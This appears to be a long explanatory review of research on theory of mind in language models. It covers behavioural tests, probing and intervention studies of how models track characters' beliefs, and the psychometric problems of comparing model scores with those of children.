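For these scores, the models had to choose without writing out any reasoning. Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024 and ten people recruited from online groups interested in AI alignment. The people did well on all four tasks. He reports that models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance without reasoning, while recent ones reached human level on the tasks about others. His claim about the older models is too broad, since GPT-4o got 90% on Teammate Knowledge.

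Of the seven models in the table, only GPT-5.2-chat did well on True vs False Belief, scoring 98%. The others scored between 53% and 63%, although all seven scored at least 77% on Teammate Knowledge. The access rule would produce this pattern. A model that tells B the contents whenever B is outside the room would get every Teammate Knowledge item right, but only half of the True vs False Belief items, because B has left the room in all of those. GPT-5.2-chat could not have scored this high by following that rule. It also could not have relied on whether the contents had changed during the story, since in some true-belief items they change while B is still watching. Its score is good evidence that it compared what B had last seen with what was in the container.

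None of the models did well on Self Knowledge without reasoning, and five of the seven scored exactly 50%. They would have been right every time if they had applied the access rule to themselves and asked B whenever they had left the room. In one story, C puts an apple in the box, the model leaves, and the other three players stay behind. Without reasoning, GPT-5 passed as if it knew the apple was still there. With reasoning, it took into account that someone could have moved the apple, and asked B. Several recent models reached human level on this task when they could reason first.

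Passing can be the better choice. A player who asks B and gets the truth earns one point and loses half a point for asking, for a total of 0.5. A player who passes earns a point with probability *p*, the chance that the apple is still in the box. Asking is therefore better only if *p* is below one half, and a player who thinks it 70% likely that nobody touched the apple should pass. Ackerman writes that he chose the point values arbitrarily. The payoffs cannot be the whole explanation, because six capable models also did poorly when he asked them directly whether they knew for certain what was in the container. They were right only 62% of the time on average, compared with 95% when he asked whether B knew.

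Ackerman interprets this as a specific difficulty in taking one's own perspective as a player. But the stories also differ in whether they mention the change. When B is ignorant, the text describes someone changing the contents after B left. Describing such a change when the model is the ignorant one would reveal the answer, so the model must consider a change that the text doesn't mention. Models may have difficulty allowing for unmentioned events regardless of whose knowledge is in question. A fair comparison would have both the model and B leave the room, then ask whether each knows for certain what is inside.

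Ackerman's controls help to identify the causes of the other failures. One replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. The capable models did almost perfectly on the two tasks about B, which shows that they understood the rules and could choose the right action once they had the information. For Self Knowledge, the list also included the fact that "things can happen while you are out of the room", which the models had overlooked. Six of the seven weakest models did not improve consistently, even though they passed a simple comprehension check. Their low scores may therefore reflect difficulty in choosing an action more than difficulty in tracking what people know.

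In a second control, the six capable models almost always named the object that B wrongly believed to be in the container. But Ackerman asked this only about false-belief stories, so a model could also have answered correctly by naming whatever had been there before. The results from longer stories are better evidence that some models kept track of the players' knowledge. Models without reasoning scored lower when stories included more changes in what the players knew or believed, but extra events alone made little difference.

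### Failures that need not be about minds

Bennett's point about needing to know what an agent wants also applies to a model taking an action test. Ackerman's game also measured whether models lied to an opponent who was about to give a right answer. The seven capable models lied when the scoring called for it only 15% of the time without reasoning, and 29% when they had the list of what everyone knew. They may not have seen the advantage of lying, but being trained by their developers to be honest would also make them lie less. Ackerman suggests that such training may be why the newest models lied less than earlier ones.

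*EnactToM* (2026) describes a test in which several agents must coordinate in a simulated environment, each deciding whom to inform and when. On its hard tasks, all seven leading models scored 0% for reliable success, which requires succeeding on repeated attempts, while averaging 45% on questions about the agents' beliefs, which were scored differently. On single attempts, the model that did best on the questions answered 63% correctly and completed 7% of the tasks. The gap is still large, but completing a long task also takes planning, memory and a series of correct moves, and one bad move can make it fail.

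When two models fail at a cooperative task, either can be responsible. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) reports on 16 models that had to communicate through nonverbal signals. Most did not produce signals that pointed consistently in one direction, and when they did, their partners failed to interpret and act on them. A low joint score could therefore come from a model that correctly inferred what its partner needed but could not signal it.

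A model may also fail to act on information that doesn't concern another agent. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examines models moving through simple grid worlds described in text, and concludes that some of their failures came from how they turned available information into action, not from missing information. Researchers could test for this in the lever task by adding a lamp beside the lever. In half the episodes, the lever-holder should let go when it sees the traveller cross, and in the other half, when the lamp comes on. A model that holds on in both halves has trouble with the action itself, while one that lets go only in the lamp episodes has trouble using what the lever-holder saw.

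## What is found inside a model that tracks a character's knowledge

When a model fails to act on what a character knows, it may lack the information or have it and not use it. Researchers can investigate which is the case in open models, whose internal computations they can read and change as the model processes a story.

### Reading activations and changing them

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. It revises the activations in a series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activations at the last token can reflect the whole story. The model uses the last token's activations to predict the next token.

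A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one fact about a story from the activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

probability that the fact holds = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b),

where the x values are activations, the w values and b are numbers that the probe learns from labelled examples, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If the probe is accurate on new stories, the activations contain the fact in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

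The model may not use a fact that a probe can detect in its activations. For example, a probe might detect whether Nora went out for coffee or tea, which has no bearing on where she thinks the card is. The probe might also be detecting something that merely accompanies the fact of interest. If every false-belief story contains the words "does not see", a probe can identify those stories by the words alone.

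A causal intervention tests whether the model uses the information. Researchers change some activations while the model is running and check whether its answer changes as predicted. They may shift the activations in a direction a probe has identified, or replace them with activations from another story. Random changes serve as a control.

Probing and intervention can identify different parts of a model's activations, as Steele, Wen and Han (2026) found in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. They gave models a text in which Anna believes a cup is blue but it is really red. A probe on one model's activations at a colour word distinguished the believed colour from the real one without error. This is not surprising, because the words just before the colour reveal which one it is. But the part of these activations that controlled which colour a model named did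 not separate belief from reality. A component fitted to control answers about Anna's belief controlled answers about reality almost as well.

The models chose between belief and reality at the end of the question, whereas a researcher using only the probe would have looked for this choice at the colour word. The models used one component for belief and another for reality. Removing the belief component from a small OLMo 2 model reduced its accuracy on questions about beliefs like Anna's from 96% to 0%, while removing a random component of the same size had almost no effect.

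### The character's belief and the true state of the world

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for a character's belief in two small open models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. They used stories from BigToM. In one, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. In the last sentence, Noor either sees the swap or does not. The researchers then added a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", and trained probes to read from each attention head whether the statement was true and whether Noor believed it.

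In Mistral, probes on many attention heads could detect whether the statement was true. Probes for Noor's belief did no better than guessing on most heads, but they were more than 80% accurate on a group of heads in the middle layers. The words "does not see" alone cannot explain this accuracy, because the correct label also depends on which statement follows the story. When Noor misses the swap, she believes the statement about oat milk but not the one about almond milk.

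Zhu and colleagues then asked the models what the character believed and shifted the activations of the most informative heads in several directions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Both" is the joint score for matched true-belief and false-belief versions.

| Direction of the push | Mistral: true belief | Mistral: false belief | Mistral: both | DeepSeek: true belief | DeepSeek: false belief | DeepSeek: both |
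|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| Towards "she believes it" | 96 | 30 | 29 | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| Away from "it is true" | 84 | 49 | 41 | 65 | 46 | 44 |
| Towards "she believes it, but it is false" | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Pushing the activations of those attention heads towards "she believes it" had almost no effect, although a probe could read the character's belief from them. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger signal about the true state of the world overpowered the signal about her belief. Pushing towards "she believes it and it is false" had the largest effect and doubled Mistral's false-belief score.

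The push raised DeepSeek's score on false-belief stories but lowered it on true-belief ones, and the share of stories it answered correctly in both versions barely changed. At 38%, that share is almost the lowest that its two separate scores allow. The push mainly made DeepSeek favour the answer that the character is mistaken, much as the word "thinks" does in other models. The result therefore does not show that the models became better at tracking what the character saw.

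Mistral's score for both versions rose from 31% to 58%, which a preference for one answer cannot produce by itself. But Mistral may already have leaned less towards the real state of things when Noor missed the swap, though not by enough to change its answer. A push that offset its general preference for reality would then make this difference show in its answers without adding any information about Noor.

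The effect partly carried over to other questions. When the researchers applied the same direction to questions about what the character will do, Mistral's false-belief score rose from 30% to 40%, with little loss on true-belief stories. On questions that required inferring a belief from an action, its false-belief score rose from 22% to 38%, but its true-belief score fell from 91% to 73%.

Bortoletto and colleagues extended these probes to more model families and sizes in 2024. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), beliefs were easier to read in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. Activations that reflected the true state of the world were fairly stable, but those that reflected another person's belief changed when the researchers varied the prompt, even in ways that should not matter. The sensitivity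 to wording seen in models' answers is therefore present in their activations before they answer.

### Who filled the bottle

None of these probes shows how a model gets from the story to the answer. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces this process step by step, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Each story is written from a template and has two characters, two containers and two contents. In one, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model must say what Bob or Carla believes one of the containers holds, or answer "unknown".

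Suppose the question is what Bob believes the bottle contains. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model finds the answer in four steps.

1. It tags each item by its order in the story. Bob is the first character, the bottle the first object and beer the first drink, while Carla, the cup and coffee each come second. The tags, called ordering IDs, do not depend on the words, so Carla would be the first character if the story began with her.
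2. At the word "beer", it stores copies of Bob's tag and the bottle's tag together with the tag "first drink". At "coffee", it does the same with the tags for Carla, the cup and the second drink.
3. When it reaches the question, it copies the tags for Bob and the bottle to the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Answer". An attention head there finds the earlier token that holds the same pair of tags and retrieves "first drink".
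4. It uses the tag "first drink" to find the word "beer" and retrieves the word itself.

The researchers call each retrieval a lookback. The third step is the binding lookback and the fourth is the answer lookback. In both, the model has already put one copy of a tag beside the information it may need and another where it would use that information. An attention head computes a list of numbers *q* from the later token and a list *k* from each earlier token. The attention it gives an earlier token is proportional to exp(*q*·*k*/√*d*), where *q*·*k* is the sum of the products of matching entries and *d* is the length of the lists. Matching tags make *q*·*k* large, so the head takes most of its information from the right token. This suits a model that reads the story before the question, because it can label every drink and later look up only the one it needs.

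The strongest evidence comes from copying activations between two stories. The first story mentions beer and then coffee, and the right answer is coffee. The second story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks, and its right answer is tea, the first drink mentioned. The researchers replaced the activations at the final colon in the first story with those from the second. When they did this after layer 56 of the model's 80 layers, the model answered "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories, but between layers 34 and 52 the same replacement consistently made it answer "beer".

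Beer is the wrong answer to the first story, and the other story never mentions it. The copied activations must therefore have carried something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the first story. An association between particular words could not produce this answer.

| Information | Where Llama-3-70B holds it | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Tags of the character and the container | At their names in the story | 20–34 |
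| The same two tags, with the drink's tag | At the drink's name | 33–38 |
| Tag of the right drink | At the final colon | 34–52 |
| Name of the right drink | At the final colon | After 56 |

The proposed steps also predict when an intervention should leave the model's answer unchanged. If the researchers change the tags at the names of the characters and containers, the change should spread to both the drinks and the question, so the two copies would still match. The answer did stay the same when the researchers tried this. When they also held the activations at the drinks fixed, so that only the question's copies changed, the model named the other drink.

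Prakash and colleagues first tried the stories on 15 models. Only three answered more than 80% of them correctly both with and without sentences about who can observe whom: Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Llama-3-70B scored 95% without those sentences and 92% with them. The interventions gave similar results in all three models, but the researchers used only stories that the model had answered correctly. The experiments explain how these three models succeed, but not what goes wrong in the other 12.

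The four steps are not specific to beliefs, since a model could use them just as well to answer "What did Bob put in the bottle?" They show that the model tracks who did what to which object, and a reader must do this before working out what anyone believes.

### What Carla does and Bob can see

The story can also include two sentences about what the characters see: "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." Bob then knows that the cup contains coffee, while Carla still does not know what is in the bottle. To explain how the model uses this information, Prakash and colleagues propose a third retrieval, the visibility lookback, in which the model forms a tag at the sentence about who can observe whom, leaves one copy there and passes another to the question. When the copies match, the model retrieves information about the observed character, so it can use something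 that only Carla did to answer a question about Bob.

The researchers tested this with pairs of stories that differed in whether one character could observe the other. In the original story the character could not, and the model answered "unknown". They then replaced activations from this story with those from the version in which the character could observe, and checked whether the model now named the drink.

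| Activations replaced | Layers at which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| Only at the sentences about who can observe whom | 10–23 |
| Only at the question and answer | After 31 |
| At both | From 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, neither replacement worked alone, but the two together did. If the information moved from one place to the other, one of the two replacements should work alone at every layer. The gap would be expected if the model matches two copies of a tag in these layers, because replacing only one copy means the two no longer match.

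The last part of the explanation is less certain. Prakash and colleagues think the model retrieves the observed character's ordering ID, which lets it find the coffee stored under Carla and the cup when asked about Bob and the cup. Their evidence is that the model does worse when they block information from earlier sentences from reaching the second sentence about observation. They call this conclusion speculative because stories with two characters are not enough to determine what the model retrieves.

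The mechanism also has a narrow range so far. With three characters, three containers and three drinks, all three models succeeded when nobody could observe anyone, but none reliably solved the version with statements about who could observe whom. The prompt also helped by stating that a character forms a belief only by performing an action or being able to observe it, so the model did not have to come up with the principle that seeing leads to knowing, only apply it.

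The characters in these restaurant stories also never have false beliefs. Each container is filled only once, so Bob is either right about its contents or doesn't know them. This makes the task closer to asking whether Nora knows where the card is than to asking where she wrongly thinks it is.

Evidence about false belief comes from a smaller set of experiments with BigToM stories like Noor's. Interventions changed Llama-3-70B's answers at roughly the same layers as before. For example, replacing activations at the sentence about what the character saw changed the answer up to layer 17, and replacing them at the question changed it after layer 26. But different parts of the activations carried the information in the two sets of stories. The model may follow the same steps in both, but it does not seem to store beliefs in the same place for every story. Prakash and colleagues describe these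 results as preliminary.

Steele and colleagues used stories in which the observer's belief can be out of date. For example, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. The researchers varied who painted first, so a model could not succeed by always naming the last colour. When they swapped the painter whom Carol saw, Qwen2.5-7B switched its answer to the other colour in 99% of 200 stories, and Mistral-7B in 99.5%. If the story stated Anna's belief outright, adding a clause about what she could see left the answer unchanged in at least 95% of cases.

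These models clearly used the sentence about what Carol saw, but a model could do that without treating it as a fact about seeing, by finding the name after "sees" and giving that person's colour. Replacing the sentence with "Carol likes Anna but not Ben" would test this, because a model that still named Anna's colour would be following the link between the two names.

Steele and colleagues also report, in a companion paper, that the mechanism that separates belief from reality works in much the same way for fictional, counterfactual and past situations. If so, it resembles a general ability to keep one version of events apart from another. Psychologists use false-photograph and false-sign stories to try to separate this ability from theory of mind. An intervention that changes a model's answer about a belief therefore doesn't prove that the mechanism is specific to minds.

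### Which answers come first in training

If false-belief answers depend on a model of the scene (a record of who did what and where things are), a language model should learn to answer questions about the scene before it learns to answer false-belief questions. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) tested this in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, using copies of models saved at different points in training. They used three sizes of OLMo 2 and several sizes of Pythia, an older family of open models trained on less than a tenth as much text.

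The false-belief stories were Trott's set of 192, including the one in which Marta moves David's wine from the garage to the fridge. For each story, the researchers also asked the model to complete four sentences about the facts: where the object started, where it ended up, who put it in its original place and who moved it.

Every Pythia model stayed near chance on the false-belief test, even the one with 12 billion parameters. So did the OLMo 2 model with one billion parameters, although it was trained on about four trillion tokens. Only the two larger OLMo 2 models improved, and only towards the end of the main stage of training. Success seems to have required both a large enough model and a lot of training text.

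In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, accuracy on questions about the object's two locations and who moved it generally rose earlier and reached a higher level than accuracy on false belief. This order is consistent with belief answers building on a model of the scene, but it could also arise because questions about the scene are easier. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that OLMo 2 also learns grammar long before it passes false-belief tests, and many models that never pass these tests learn grammar too.

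Two of the model's errors are hard to reconcile with a single, coherent record of the scene:

- Throughout training, it tended to name the person who moved the object even when the question was who had put it in its original place. It could favour the garage as David's belief without being able to say that David had put the wine there.
- When the last sentence was "Marta thinks the wine is in the", it favoured the garage, although Marta had just moved the wine to the fridge herself. It leaned further towards the garage if David had missed the move, which has no bearing on what Marta knows.

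A person who tracked beliefs by tracking the scene would not make the second error. David's ignorance seems to have affected the model's answer no matter whom the question named. Rivière and colleagues conclude that the model may have several overlapping sensitivities instead of one ability to reason about minds. The model also tended to name the person who moved the object even when they worded the factual questions more simply.

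The late improvement on false belief may not mean that the model got better at distinguishing what David saw from what he missed. Accuracy rose suddenly on false-belief stories that ended with an action, such as David going to get the wine. At about the same time, it dropped suddenly on true-belief stories that ended with "thinks". A general shift towards naming the original place would produce both changes, and the model could have acquired that preference late in training.

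An intervention could test the dependence more directly than the order of learning does. Researchers could change the activations that encode where the wine was at the start and see whether the model's answer about David changes too. The lookback experiments in Llama-3-70B come close to this, because changing the stored links between characters, containers and drinks changed the model's answers about belief. We can't assume the same is true of OLMo 2, because the instruction-trained 13-billion-parameter version answered only 52% of the restaurant questions correctly without statements about who could observe whom, and 36% with them.

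### Sight that the story does not state

The lookback experiments are good evidence that, in the restaurant stories, the model does more than pick a drink that goes with a name. It used the order of items in the story, kept track of which character had acted on which container, and changed its answer according to who could observe whom. The researchers could predict and disrupt the steps it followed. Such a procedure can still be quite mechanical, and a short computer program could follow it.

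The visibility lookback starts from a sentence that states what one character can observe. The stories about Noor and Carol also contain such a sentence, so the model does not have to infer what a character can perceive. It must infer this when David goes out for snacks while Marta moves the wine, or when a folder stands between Nora and the card. Nobody has shown that models form the same kind of visibility tag in those cases. Researchers could look for one by replacing "Bob cannot observe Carla's actions" with "Bob is in the cellar while Carla fills the cup" and repeating the interventions.

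When the input is a picture, the model must also judge the character's line of sight. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that linear probes on the attention heads of multimodal models can distinguish different combinations of beliefs. This suggests that some information about beliefs is available inside a model when it processes images, but a probe cannot show that the model obtained this information by working out what someone could see, or that it used a lookback to answer. To test that, researchers could take two photographs that differ only in where the folder stands, replace the model's activations for one with those for the other, and see whether its answer about Nora's knowledge changes.

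Even a positive result would concern only whether Nora can see the card, which is a Level 1 judgement. The visibility tag appears to record that one character can observe another's actions, but nothing in the lookback mechanism works out that a 6 looks like a 9 from the opposite side. A model could therefore have a reliable visibility lookback and still make egocentric errors on every Level 2 question.

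The experiments also measure only answers to questions. Van Duijn and colleagues argue that the decisive test for models that act would be to alter a represented belief during a game such as Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Researchers would check whether the model's moves changed, without asking it about beliefs. Van Duijn and colleagues know of no study that has done this. The closest result comes from the lever task, where interventions hardly changed the models' answers about releasing the lever.

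## Whether the human pattern can be used to interpret a model's scores

When an autistic child can say whether another person sees a toy but not where that person thinks it is, psychologists often infer a specific difficulty with beliefs. It is tempting to reason the same way about a language model. If a model does well on what a character perceives and badly on what the character believes, it would have trouble with beliefs in particular, and with the opposite scores it would have trouble with other viewers. But the child's scores support the inference only together with three premises:

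- The items make the demands on the child that the tester thinks they make.
- The child and the comparison group are equally good at everything else the items require, such as following a story.
- The test is measurement invariant, so the same score means the same thing in both groups.

To support these premises, psychologists had to ask control questions about the marble, match groups by verbal mental age or mental rotation, and use the false-photograph test to rule out a general difficulty with outdated information. Extending the inference to models would require the premises to hold between children and models, which differ far more than two groups of children do.

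### What the items demand of a model

A child sees the table from their own position, whereas a model has the whole text of a story or the camera's view in an image. A single habit can therefore make a model fail both false-belief and Level 2 perspective-taking questions. Suppose a model tends to answer with whatever the prompt presents as the case. Given a written story, it will name the object's real location and fail the false-belief question, but it can still say who was in the room because the text states that. Given a photograph of a card, it will repeat the printed string and fail the Level 2 question. A tester who used only one format would conclude that the model had trouble with beliefs, if the tests were stories, or with viewpoints, if they were photographs.

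Turning an acted scene into text also changes what a respondent pays attention to. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, point out that a child watching puppets chooses what to attend to, while a reader assumes that the writer mentioned each detail for a reason. They imagine adding two sentences to the story about the transparent bag of popcorn, saying that Sam can neither smell nor taste what is inside. These facts would be too obvious to notice in an acted scene, but in print they can suggest that Sam has to rely on the label. A reader who then answers "chocolate" has followed the reasonable conversational rule that details are mentioned because they matter.

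Children and models also differ in how familiar they are with the tests. A four-year-old has probably never heard the Sally-Anne story, but *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines (2025)* argues that well-known theory-of-mind items are likely to be in the web text used to train models. Hu and colleagues describe a further problem, "training away", in which the developer of a closed model can train it on items it failed, so that it later passes them while its way of answering stays the same. Both problems would raise scores on belief stories in the standard form. Text that describes how a table looks from each of its four sides is presumably much rarer, so a model would get less of this help with Level 2 questions.

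### Matching the other abilities

Hamilton and colleagues could look for typically developing children who were as good at mental rotation as the autistic children. Models have no mental age to match, and their other abilities can be very uneven. In FlipSet, for example, the models on average could hardly rotate a string, so a low score on what the monkey sees is not evidence of a specific difficulty with taking the monkey's perspective.

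Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the term "auxiliary factors" for obstacles of this general kind, which can make a system fail a test of an ability it has. They describe three kinds in language models.

An auxiliary task demand is an extra skill that a test happens to require. For example, models did well on analogies between strings of letters, but their scores dropped when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Some took the drop to mean that the models could not reason by analogy. Others replied that the shuffled version required counting positions in the new alphabet, which models do poorly without a tool. The arithmetic in CogToM's question about the die is also an auxiliary demand.

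The second kind is a limit on computation during the test. A model that must answer at once fails some problems that it can solve by writing out intermediate steps. This limit may partly explain the low scores on CogToM's question about the table. The third is interference, in which a model has learned a general method but another process disrupts it. Small networks trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) can keep giving memorised answers after they have learned a general method. The effect of the word "thinks" on the OLMo models might be interference, but nobody has shown that these models have a working general method.

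Spatial transformation is harder to classify. Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as auxiliary only if it is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. Rotating a scene is independent of judging whether Nora can see the card, but judging which digit she sees requires little else. A model that cannot rotate a 6 does lack Level 2 perspective-taking for that card, but its failure is weak evidence about whether it understands that Nora has her own view.

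Since models cannot be matched the way children are, a tester has to build the controls into the test. Each question about a mind would be paired with one that requires the same reading, memory and spatial reasoning but does not involve a mind, such as what the card would look like if someone turned it, or where it is in Omar's photograph. The tester would then compare the model's scores on the two kinds of question. People and models also need equivalent preparation. Millière and Rathkopf cite a study of long nested sentences in which people appeared to outperform models, but the people had received instructions and practice. When Lampinen gave models a few worked examples, they did as well as people or better.

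### When equal scores mean different things

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the standard formula for relating a score to an ability:

*X* = *α* + *λξ* + *ε*,

where *X* is the score on an item or a set of items, *ξ* is the respondent's ability, *λ* is how strongly the score depends on that ability, *α* is the score a respondent would get with none of it, and *ε* is noise. Measurement invariance requires that two respondents with the same *ξ* have the same chances of each score, whichever population they come from.

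Suppose, with invented numbers, that ability *ξ* runs from 0 to 1 and that children's average score on false-belief stories is 0.1 + 0.8*ξ*. A child who scores 50% then has an ability of 0.5. If familiar plots add 0.2 to a model's average score, that score is 0.3 + 0.8*ξ*, and 50% corresponds to an ability of only 0.25. Scores rise with ability at the same rate in both populations, but equal scores don't indicate equal ability.

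This problem especially affects arguments from a dissociation, because they compare scores on two different tests. A higher starting level on belief stories, or a lower one on photographs, creates a gap between the two scores even if the underlying abilities are equal. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, therefore requires equal starting levels as well as an equal *λ* before anyone compares people's and models' average scores.

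Researchers have checked invariance mostly on personality and attitude questionnaires, with poor results. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave personality and risk-preference tests to 56 models. They attribute 81% to 90% of the differences between models to a tendency to favour one end of the scale or one labelled option whatever the item says, compared with 9% to 16% of the differences between people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which three models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites, and their answers did not group into the five factors found in people.

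These findings don't transfer directly to theory-of-mind tests, which have right and wrong answers. But a model with the same response habit can score well on questions whose right answer never changes, such as SimpleToM's question about awareness. For belief stories, the most relevant evidence comes from Trott and colleagues, who found that the models' probabilities did not fully capture how people used information about what the character had seen. This suggests that the stories don't work the same way for people and models, at least for the models they tested.

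In the table, a "human-like" profile means better scores on perception than on belief, and a "reversed" profile means the opposite. Because none of the three premises is secure, features of the tests could produce either profile.

| Feature of the test or the model | Effect on scores | Profile it favours |
|---|---|---|
| The text states who was present or what they saw | Raises perception scores | Human-like |
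| The prompt includes events the character missed | Lowers false-belief scores | Human-like |
| Credit for belief requires several right answers together | Lowers belief scores | Human-like |
| False-belief plots are familiar from training | Raises false-belief scores, may lower true-belief scores | Reversed |
| The image shows the camera's view | Lowers Level 2 scores | Reversed |
| The model is poor at spatial transformation | Lowers Level 2 scores | Reversed |
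| The model may not write out its working | Lowers scores on questions that take more steps | Reversed in CogToM |

The first three rows describe the 2024 battery built from ToMi and FANToM fairly well, and the last four describe CogToM and the image tests. None of the rows depends on a model understanding seeing better than believing, or the reverse, though such a difference could still exist. More than one row can apply to the same test.

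### Two abilities in two formats

A better way to look for two separate abilities is to measure each in more than one format. The psychologists Campbell and Fiske developed a procedure for this, the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which compares correlations between tests of the same ability with correlations between tests that share only a method.

A useful study of perspective-taking and belief would give every model at least four tests. In two of them, one in text and one in images, the model has to work out what another agent sees. In the other two, also one in text and one in images, it has to work out what another agent believes. The next table uses invented correlations to show what different outcomes would look like.

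| Pair of tests | What the pair shares | Two abilities | Format effects only | Mostly model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in text, seen in images | Ability | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Believed in text, believed in images | Ability | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Seen in text, believed in text | Format | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Seen in images, believed in images | Format | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Seen in text, believed in images | Neither | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
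| Believed in text, seen in images | Neither | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.67 |

Campbell and Fiske require the correlations in the first two rows to be clearly above zero, higher than those in the last two rows, and higher than those in the middle two. The "two abilities" column meets all three conditions. Models that are good at judging what others see in stories are also good at it in pictures, but this ability only weakly predicts how well they judge beliefs. A gap between a model's perception and belief scores would then be worth explaining.

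In the "format effects only" column, a model's score on belief in text predicts its score on perception in text but hardly predicts its score on belief in images. In this case, the tests measure how well a model handles stories and how well it handles pictures. If researchers compared perception in images with belief in text, as readers do when they compare the image tests with the false-belief stories, the two scores would be nearly unrelated. It would look as if perception and belief were separate abilities, even though the difference in format produced the result.

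The last column shows a difficulty that hardly arises with people. Larger models tend to do better on almost everything, so almost all scores correlate, and a researcher could mistake this pattern for evidence of a single general ability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed a large set of published benchmark results and found one dominant factor, which appeared to represent model size.

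Taking size into account can reveal a pattern underneath. If each of the four tests correlates 0.8 with size, the correlation that remains between two of them once size is held constant is

(*r* − 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = (*r* − 0.64) / 0.36.

The value falls from 0.76 to 0.33 for tests that share an ability and from 0.67 to 0.08 for the others. The pattern had looked like one general ability, but it now resembles a weaker version of the "two abilities" column. With other numbers, the pattern might disappear.

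High agreement between formats is not enough. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations (2026)* applies the procedure to six personality facets of simulated users, each measured by three methods. Measurements of the same facet by different methods correlated 0.73 on average. The correlation was reliably above zero in 99% of 360 comparisons, but only 68% of the comparisons met all three conditions. For one facet, creative imagination, the correlation between methods was higher than the correlations between different facets measured by the same method in only 18% of its comparisons.

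Nothing as complete exists for visual perspective-taking and belief. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind (2026)* reports results for nine models on the Director Task and on a test with animated triangles, which people often describe as if the triangles had intentions. The models' rankings on the two tests correlated at −0.19, but with nine models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.5. Even a precise correlation would be hard to interpret, because one measure was the gap between two scores and the other was the distance from typical people's answers. FlipSet's correlation between rotation and Level 2 scores corresponds to a middle row of the table, because the two tests shared a format.

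### How many models are enough

Even with 24 models, the number in FlipSet's control experiment, the estimate of a correlation would be imprecise. An observed correlation of 0.65 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.33 to 0.83, and that assumes the models are independent cases.

The models are not independent cases, because developers build the models in a family, such as Qwen, from much the same text, by similar methods, and often with the same image-processing component. Suppose the 24 models come from six families of four, and family accounts for 70% of the variation in scores. A standard correction for clustered samples divides the number of models by 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.7, or 3.1, which leaves the equivalent of about eight independent cases. With so few, a single family trained on puzzles about rooms and viewpoints could create a strong correlation by itself.

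Repeated runs are still less independent, since they all use the same learned parameters. Lin warns against counting them as separate participants and recommends analysing cluster averages or using statistical methods that allow for clustering. Benchmark researchers often don't compare results statistically at all. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 16% of the benchmark articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to do so.

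### What it would mean for a model to have the ability

Part of the disagreement about models comes from two meanings of "having" a theory of mind. Hu and colleagues describe the ability as a procedure for inferring a mental state from an observed action. Having it can mean inferring the same mental states as a person, or using the same procedure to infer them. They suggest that most favourable claims about models rest on matching answers, while most unfavourable ones rest on altered stories meant to expose a different procedure. Both kinds of claim can be correct, since a model could reach the same answers as a person by a different procedure.

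Their example is the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection and reaches for the dot. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but that would be no reason to doubt the test in children. The same reply applies to Kosinski's dilemma about false-belief tests.

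Researchers infer from autistic children's scores that one part of the process behind their answers works and another does not. A model with the same passes and failures matches the children only in its answers. Hu and colleagues distinguish matching answers from matching the process that produces them, and on that distinction, drawing the same inference about a model requires other evidence, such as interventions on its activations.

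But it is unclear which human procedure a model should match. Hu and colleagues list several proposals, including that people apply a theory of how minds work, that they simulate the other person's decision, and that they link visible cues directly to mental states. Pearson's results suggest that autistic and typically developing children may reach the same Level 2 answer in different ways. If a child who mentally turns the panda counts as having judged what Susan sees, a model should not lose credit for doing the same.

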